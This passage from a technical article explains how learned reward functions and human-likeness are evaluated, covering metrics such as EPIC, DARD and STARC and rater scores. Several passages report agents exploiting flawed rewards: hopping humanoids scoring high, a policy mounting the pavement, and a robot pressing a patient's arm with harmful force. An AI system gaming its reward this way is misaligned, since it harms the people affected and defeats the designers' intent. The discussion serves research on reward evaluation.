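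Waymo researchers designed the score and ran the test, so an independent repeat would be useful. The test may also have used only trajectories that raters had already judged. Such a trajectory is at zero distance from itself, so its score is usually just its rating. In that case, the 82% shows that raters tend to agree with a simulator, but not that the trust regions and the decay give sensible scores to new plans.

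Across 19 entries to the challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between displacement error and Rater Feedback Score. One entry, WayNet, had one of the lowest displacement errors but a lower Rater Feedback Score than most. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider the rater-based approach new and in need of broader testing. They point out that ratings depend on the instructions raters receive and on how researchers present the scene.

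### Allowing for differences in timing

Ratings are expensive, and for many learned rewards we want to know whether the behaviour is humanlike rather than good. Several automatic measures test this.

Dynamic time warping compares two trajectories after stretching or compressing parts of them in time to make them match as well as possible. Each moment in one trajectory is paired with one or more moments in the other, always in order, and the distance is the smallest total over all permitted pairings. A computer finds it by filling in a table:

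D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ]

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the person's position at step i and the policy's position at step j. D(i, j) is the smallest total distance over all the ways of matching the two trajectories up to those steps.

Suppose a person's hand is at 0, 0, 2 and 4 cm at four successive moments, because the person waits before moving. The policy starts at once and goes slightly too far, to 0, 2, 4 and 5 cm. The best alignment is:

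| Person | Policy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, 0 cm | Step 1, 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Step 2, 0 cm | Step 1, 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Step 3, 2 cm | Step 2, 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Step 4, 4 cm | Step 3, 4 cm | 0 cm |
| Step 4, 4 cm | Step 4, 5 cm | 1 cm |

The warped distance is 1 cm, which is the overshoot. Comparing the hands at the same moments gives 0 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 cm, most of it due to the delay. Time warping therefore suits tasks where pace doesn't matter, but it doesn't detect when a policy brakes too late.

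Time warping also doesn't correct the bias towards average behaviour. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages the warped distance over every pairing of a human recording with a rollout. In the earlier example of a corridor with an obstacle in the middle, that average is about 1 m both for a policy that walks into the obstacle and for one that passes left or right as people do.

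### Comparing whole distributions

The Wasserstein distance compares two sets of behaviour instead of pairs of trajectories. If each recording and each rollout is a point, the distance is the smallest average movement that would place the rollouts on top of the recordings. In the corridor, a policy that copies people has a distance of zero because its left-hand rollouts can be matched with left-hand recordings. Every rollout of the policy that walks into the obstacle has to move 1 m.

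With few recordings, the Wasserstein distance is unreliable, since even two sets of recordings of the same person will differ. Researchers may also pool the states from all the trajectories and compare those, which needs fewer trajectories but loses the order of events. The comparison may therefore not distinguish a hand opening a door from a hand closing it, because both can pass through the same positions.

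Likelihood is the probability that the policy gives to what the person actually did. It suits maximum-entropy IRL, which already assigns probabilities to trajectories, and it doesn't favour a policy for varying too little. In the earlier fingertip example, squared error preferred an exaggerated reward, with a spread of 1 cm, to the correct one, which reproduced people's spread of 3 cm. For a bell-shaped spread of s cm, the expected negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, is a constant plus

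ln s + 9 / (2s²)

This is 1.6 for the correct reward and 4.5 for the exaggerated one, so likelihood prefers the right one.

Likelihood works poorly for a deterministic policy, which gives zero probability to any recording it doesn't match exactly. Likelihood also penalises occasional disasters only lightly. A simulated driver that copies people on half its drives and crashes on the other half still gives each recording half the probability that a perfect copy would, so its log-likelihood is only 0.69 lower per drive. When researchers compute likelihood one step at a time, as Baniodeh and colleagues did in training, each prediction starts from where the person really was, so the measure doesn't capture what happens after the policy drifts.

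Feature matching compares a policy's averages with people's, such as mean speed or mean distance from the car in front. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A policy whose expected totals all match people's therefore earns as much true reward as people do on average, whatever the weights are. If the totals don't quite match, the difference in expected reward is at most the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by the size of its feature's weight. The guarantee fails if the comparison leaves out a feature people care about.

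The corridor, where people pass 1 m to either side of the obstacle's centre, shows how much the measures differ:

| Measure | Walks into the obstacle | Always passes on the left | Passes left or right, as people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 m² | 2 m² | 2 m² |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 m | 1 m | 0 |
| Probability given to a recording | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Gap in average sideways position | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
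| Gap in average distance from the obstacle | 1 m | 0 | 0 |

Wasserstein distance and likelihood both identify the perfect copy. The policy that always passes on the left gives zero probability to half the recordings, so the likelihood of the whole set under that policy is zero. Each feature average on its own rules out only one of the two wrong policies, but together they rule out both.

### A realism score for simulated traffic

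The Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge, a competition to simulate realistic traffic, combines several of these ideas. Cornelisse explains in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that the score is based on 32 runs of each policy from the same start. A program measures features such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, and makes a histogram of each one. It then looks up how probable the recorded driver's values are under the histograms and combines nine such likelihoods into one score.

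A policy can therefore score well without following the recorded path, as long as it drives in a similar way. But Cornelisse shows that on recordings with no collisions or off-road driving, replaying the human trajectory 32 times scored 0.82 and random driving scored 0.45. Even perfect imitation doesn't score 1, so the raw number is hard to interpret without these reference points.

Collisions and off-road driving make up half the score, which counts only whether each run had such an event. Adding one collision to each of the 32 human replays reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single replay barely changed it. The histograms also don't capture timing, so a car that accelerates hard at the wrong moment can score as well as one that does so at the right moment.

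Errors in the data make this worse. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% contained off-road driving. Cornelisse believes almost all the collisions are labelling mistakes, because the recordings are of ordinary driving. A hypothetical driver who moved exactly like the recorded people but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the competition's leaderboard. That ranking is approximate, because the leaderboard uses different scenes and scores vary between scenes. Cornelisse recommends scoring safety separately from human-likeness and taking account of when things happen.

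### Human judges and a robot hand

Guo and colleagues assessed the same behaviour with time warping, Wasserstein distance and human judges. Their agents controlled a simulated hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. They trained three agents with standard reinforcement-learning methods (IQL, SAC and RLPD), using the tasks' own rewards rather than learned ones. They trained three more by combining each of those methods with their own, MAQ, which limits an agent to short sequences of actions learned from human demonstrations. The seventh agent was a behavioural clone.

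Each task had 25 human recordings, 22 for training and three for testing. The researchers rescaled both distances so that a random agent scores 0 and the test recordings, compared with one another, score 1. An agent further from people than the random one has a negative score. Nineteen judges then watched pairs of videos, one of a person's demonstration and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought was human. An agent that was impossible to tell from a person would win half the time. The averages over the four tasks were:

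| Agent | Time warping (states) | Wasserstein (states) | Chosen as human | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAQ with RLPD | 0.56 | 0.61 | 39% | 52% |
| MAQ with SAC | 0.56 | 0.59 | 34% | 28% |
| MAQ with IQL | 0.63 | 0.64 | 32% | 39% |
| Behavioural clone | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24% | 11% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.08 | 24% | 68% |
| SAC | −0.49 | −0.17 | 19% | 19% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.38 | 13% | 14% |

By all three measures, the MAQ agents were more human-like than the others, but the order within each group depended on the measure. Among the four agents without MAQ, IQL was the closest to people by both distances, yet judges chose it least often. Among the MAQ agents, the version with IQL was closest by both distances, but judges preferred the version with RLPD. In a further test, where judges also compared agents with one another, SAC came last instead of IQL.

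Chance could explain some of this disagreement. Each agent appeared in one question per judge and task, or 76 questions, so the 13% and 24% figures have margins of error of roughly 8 and 10 percentage points. The gap between the two groups is more reliable than the order within each group.

On the distance measures, an agent that fails at a task can score as more humanlike than one that succeeds. In the hammering task, MAQ with IQL never drove the nail in, but its actions scored 0.92 for similarity to people's under time warping. RLPD succeeded every time and scored 0.37. The 22 human training recordings, all successful, score about 0.83 on the same scale, based on the paper's raw figures. Under time warping, then, the agent that always failed was closer to the test recordings than other human recordings were. Under the Wasserstein distance, that agent and the training recordings both scored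 0.84.

Judges can notice details that a distance doesn't identify. RLPD opened the door in 96% of trials, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand and pulled without a proper grip. One judge wrote that the hand seemed to be "glitching" through the handle. RLPD's time-warping score for states on this task was −0.06, which also indicated that its behaviour was unlike a person's, but only the judges' comments explained why.

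## Can the reward itself be compared, instead of the behaviour it produces?

Researchers can compare two reward functions directly, without computing a policy for either. This works best in simulation, where the true reward is known. With real people, researchers have to check the learned reward in other ways, such as testing whether it ranks trajectories the way those people do.

### Why subtraction fails

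The obvious way to compare two rewards is to subtract one from the other in every situation and average the squared differences. Rescaling a reward can make the result large without changing the optimal policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the result can also be tiny when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. For example, if a commuter's three routes have true rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, a learned reward that swaps the first and last values reverses the ranking, but the average squared difference is only about 0.027.

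| Learned rewards for the three routes | Mean squared difference from the true rewards | Ranking of the routes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, −10 | 65.3 | Correct |
| −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.027 | Reversed |

If an analyst picked the learned reward with the smaller difference, the commuter would take the worst route. Potential shaping, like rescaling, can make equivalent rewards seem very different. A useful distance must not depend on scale or shaping, but it must still reflect differences that affect behaviour.

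### EPIC

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions. It compares rewards on transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.

1. Remove the shaping. The analyst replaces each reward with its canonical form:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

   Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and γ is the discount factor. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels it. The term with s′ does the same for arrivals, and the last term removes any constant.
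2. Choose a sample of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, for instance by recording a policy that moves at random. Calculate both canonical rewards for every transition in the sample.
3. Find the correlation ρ between the two sets of numbers, and convert it into a distance:

   distance = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

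In the earlier bridge example, shaping added 9 points for driving onto the bridge and took away 10 for driving off. It also takes away 1 point for staying on the bridge and adds nothing for staying on the road. If half of the randomly drawn states are on the bridge, the average reward is 4.5 for a move that starts on the road, −5.5 for one that starts on the bridge, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for driving onto the bridge is therefore

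9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0

The other three moves also come to zero, so nobody reading the canonical reward would conclude that the commuter likes bridges.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy makes a transition more often than the coverage distribution samples it. If the coverage distribution never samples a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

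The limit is also loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200 points. A distance of 0.1 (a correlation of 0.98) guarantees only that the loss is at most 160 points, even if K has its lowest possible value of 1. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether EPIC is useful at ordinary distances.

### Does a small distance predict a good policy?

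EPIC can detect differences that a rollout would miss. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a nine-square grid that have the same optimal route if every move succeeds. Their policies would have identical trajectory errors, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal routes differ, because one reward puts a large penalty on a cliff beside the shorter path.

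They also tested EPIC in the maze described earlier, where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They learned one reward from true reward values, one from preferences between trajectories, and two by adversarial IRL. They wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near a distant spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. After measuring each reward's distance from the true reward in the original maze, they moved the wall and trained new policies. Policies trained on the true reward scored −6.59 in the changed maze.

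| Reward | Distance, expert's transitions | Distance, mixture of expert and random | True score in the changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.930 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

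The EPIC distances clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even though the policies ran in a maze not used to compute them. With only four learned rewards, this result is better evidence that EPIC can tell good rewards from bad ones than that it can rank rewards of similar quality.

Mirage looked almost perfect on the expert's transitions because the expert never goes near the misleading spot. Random movement alone rarely reached the spot and gave a distance of 0.017. The mixture exposed the problem because it got round the wall and then strayed from the goal. Recordings of skilled people resemble the expert's transitions, so an analyst who computes EPIC only on demonstrations could miss a fault like this.

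*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) later reported less encouraging results for systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a simulated robot on it, and revises the code based on the results. The paper measured the EPIC distance between the rewards generated by four such systems and the reference reward supplied with each of fourteen tasks. Average distances were roughly 0.2 to 0.45, well below the 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. But closeness to the reference didn't predict how well the robots did. The rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on the other, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

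The choice of transitions may be part of the cause, because they all came from policies that were already competent. EPIC also, by design, doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from. A shaped reward and an unshaped one can have an EPIC distance of zero even though a robot with limited training time succeeds with only one of them.

Researchers still use EPIC to evaluate new reward models. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the distance between the true reward and rewards computed by vision-language models, which process both images and text. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a simplified version that computes a distance from the correlation between predicted and true rewards along each trajectory, then averages these distances. This version can miss serious mistakes. Suppose the true rewards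 are 0, 5 and 10 along a good attempt and 0, 1 and 2 along a bad one, and a model swaps the two sets. The correlation within each attempt is perfect, so the average distance is zero, even though the model gives the bad attempt the higher total.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form uses every combination of state, action and next state. The earlier gallery, with 100 squares and five actions, has 50,000 combinations, but only 500 can occur if each action from a given square always leads to the same next square. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable on the impossible combinations. For example, a reward function for a home robot is never trained on the robot teleporting across the room.

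Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Now S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still pair an S′ with an S″ that can't follow it, but the two states will be close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

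Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on a simulated arm that reaches for a target, using transitions from random movement:

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | True reward earned by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but a gap of 0.014 is little indication that one policy will earn less than half as much as the other.

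A second environment, where an agent must avoid bouncing balls, supports their explanation of what goes wrong. A reward learned from reward values had an EPIC distance of 0.690, although policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. When the researchers included impossible transitions in the training data, the distance fell to 0.014.

DARD assumes the dynamics will stay the same, whereas EPIC is meant to allow for changes in them. It also works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then hides the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues warn that this happens with smooth rewards and short time steps. Motion-capture recordings of reaching have very short time steps, so DARD is probably a poor choice for many of the arm studies described earlier.

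Both distances are also less reliable when the sample is small. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) added random shaping to a constant reward in a world of eight states and calculated EPIC's canonical form 1,000 times. The result should always be zero, and it was when every transition was available. With about a third of the transitions missing, the standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. Their own distance, SRRD, relies more on the transitions that the sample contains. When agents in a grid could only move to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation that didn't remove shaping, while SRRD did much better.

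### A guarantee in both directions

Two reward functions can also have a small EPIC distance and still favour opposite actions. Suppose a driver can choose only which road to take, and it rains in any given minute with probability one half, whatever the driver does. Both reward functions give 100 points for a minute of rain, but one adds a point for taking the motorway and the other adds a point for taking the back road. Rain accounts for nearly all the variation in both, so their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01. EPIC's regret limit still holds, but only because it is proportional to the size of the reward, which here comes mostly from rain.

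Skalse and colleagues therefore measure regret as a share of what is at stake, meaning the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. Their distances, called STARC metrics (from "standardised reward comparison"), put each reward into a canonical form, divide it by its overall size, and measure how far apart the results are. One canonical form is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

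V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as random driving, and S′ is the state that follows. This transformation removes potential shaping and also redistribution between an action's possible outcomes, which EPIC and DARD leave in. In the rain example, V already includes the expected effect of rain, so that effect cancels. If the fixed policy picks roads at random, the two rewards become exact opposites, with the motorway getting 0.5 and the back road −0.5 under one, and the reverse under the other.

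For any STARC metric in a given finite environment, there are positive constants L and U such that

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret / amount at stake ≤ U × distance

Worst-case regret is the largest loss of true reward that can result from switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as highly. The distance between the two rewards puts both an upper and a lower limit on this regret, so a small distance guarantees that any such loss is small, and a large distance guarantees that some such switch would lose a lot of true reward. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

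Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how well each distance between rewards correlated with the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC metric, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC, so the STARC metric was a clear but modest improvement.

The distance is harder to calculate in larger environments. For a simulated reaching arm, the researchers had to estimate it from samples. Unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart and opposite rewards 2 apart. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been zero apart, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so they were usable for ranking but not as absolute measurements. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that calculating V can take as much computing as learning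 a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid.

### Regret and rare mistakes

The standard laboratory test is still to measure regret under a reward that the researchers wrote themselves, as in the museum study's grid world. This directly measures the harm done in that environment, but it has the same weaknesses as other tests that rely on an optimised policy in a single environment. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of a world where actions have no effect, so every learned reward has zero regret.

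Low regret doesn't require an accurate reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues class a regret-based measure as the weakest of those they consider, because it only requires the learned reward to identify the best action. Their strongest measures require the learned reward to match the true values throughout.

Comparing learned and true rewards on held-out data takes less compute than comparing behaviour, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose one in 10,000 recorded driving decisions is to mount the pavement. The true reward is −10 for mounting the pavement and 0 for staying on the road. The learned reward also gives 0 for the road, but gives +10 for the pavement. Its mean squared error on the recordings is 400/10,000, or 0.04, which looks excellent, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward will mount the pavement every time.

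Keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour may not be enough to prevent this. A common method adds a penalty for departing from the original policy. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the result is an exponential reweighting of that policy:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(learned reward / β)

A higher β means a stronger penalty. With β = 1, the pavement's weight is 0.0001 × e¹⁰, or about 2.2, compared with 1 for the road, so the policy would mount the pavement in 69% of decisions, with an average true reward of about −6.9.

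In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that policies optimised for rewards learned from people's preferences moved outside the range of the training data, where they scored highly under the learned reward and poorly under the true one. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the state all made the problem worse.

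Retraining the reward as the policy changes can help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this for language models for summarisation and chat, giving more weight to training examples the current policy was likely to produce. This improved the results, but reweighting can't make up for examples nobody collected.

### When there is no true reward

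The distances EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a second reward function to compare with the learned one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable for datasets that contain true rewards, but recordings of people reaching, driving or walking round a museum don't contain true rewards.

Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data. If the stand-in's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε, then a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. But nobody can measure ε without access to the true reward.

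Even a carefully designed reference reward can be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used reference rewards for several tasks, including making a simulated humanoid walk and crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward on the walking and crawling tasks, but two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. A learned reward that matched such a reference perfectly would reward the hopping and rocking too.

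Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting large clusters more, since several methods have then reached similar answers. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but most assume that people act nearly optimally. They would tend to agree on the wrong target for the person who aims for 10 cm and always stops the slider at 8 cm.

Nyanhongo and colleagues used reward distances to identify which agent a learned reward came from, a task that doesn't require the true reward. They learned several rewards from each agent, then matched each new reward to the closest known ones. For simulated and human demonstrations of robot manipulation, with rewards learned by adversarial IRL, accuracy was 91.8% with SRRD, 87.1% with EPIC and 85.9% with a plain correlation. The learned rewards evidently contain stable information about the agent, but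 it could be about habits and mistakes as much as goals, since these also distinguish agents.

### Asking people to rank pairs

An analyst can instead show people pairs of trajectories, ask which one in each pair is better, and count how often the learned reward gives that one the higher total. Random guessing would agree with people half the time. With 100 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a test this small can identify a very bad reward but can't tell two fairly good ones apart.

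The trajectories in a pair should start and end in the same states. Gleave and colleagues show that if they don't, reward shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still change their total rewards by any amount.

The choice of which pairs of runs to compare matters more than the number of pairs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can confuse running right with getting the coin. Pairs from the ordinary game would not distinguish the two goals, no matter how many were compared. A single pair distinguishes them if the coin is on the left and one run collects it while the other goes right and misses it.

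Pairs that include rollouts from the optimised policy are also useful, because optimisation tends to find situations that the learned reward overrates. In the pavement example, people would see the fault in the first such rollout. Some automated systems already use a simpler ranking check. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD stores earlier trajectories and trains a policy on a new reward only if that reward scores the successful trajectories above the failed ones.

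A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still produce the wrong behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. The earlier pedestrian crosses safely nine times in ten and otherwise has a near miss. When a near miss was worth −1, stepping out was worth 0.8, more than the 0.5 for waiting. If a near miss is worth −100 instead, stepping out is worth −9.1 and the pedestrian should wait. Both rewards rank a safe crossing first, waiting second and a near miss last. The analyst therefore also has to ask about risks, for instance whether people would rather wait or accept a one-in-ten chance of a near miss.

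Human raters can judge a policy only by what they can perceive. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters judged whether a robot had completed its task. Their judgments correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting a patient. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Raters can't see force in a video, so they would also need the force measurements.

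### Changing one detail of a trajectory

A counterfactual trajectory is a copy of a real one with something changed. Comparing the total rewards of the two shows what the learned reward depends on, without a new policy or recording. In the earlier slider example, a person stopped at 8 cm with the mark at 10 cm, and two costs fitted equally well. Suppose the analyst moves the mark to 20 cm on paper and leaves the slider at 8 cm. The effort cost rises from 20 to 160, while the fixed-spot cost stays at zero, which shows that the fixed-spot cost does not depend on the mark.

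The same method can reveal trade-offs inside a reward that is too complicated to read, such as a neural network. Suppose a driver takes 60 seconds to cover a stretch of road and never gets closer than 20 m to the lorry in front. A learned reward gives this drive −65. The analyst constructs a second drive that takes 40 seconds and comes within 5 m of the lorry, and the learned reward gives it −60. The analyst then varies the second drive's time and finds that it scores higher than the first whenever it saves more than 15 seconds. Drivers can then judge whether saving 15 seconds is worth following a lorry that closely, which is much easier than judging whether the network's weights are right.

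The altered drive has to be one the car could make, or its score under the learned reward may be as arbitrary as the score for a teleporting robot. Comparing whole trajectories is safer than comparing single steps, because shaping can distort single-step comparisons. The method also depends on which changes the analyst thinks to make. If every altered drive stays on the road, the comparisons won't show that the learned reward favours driving on the pavement.
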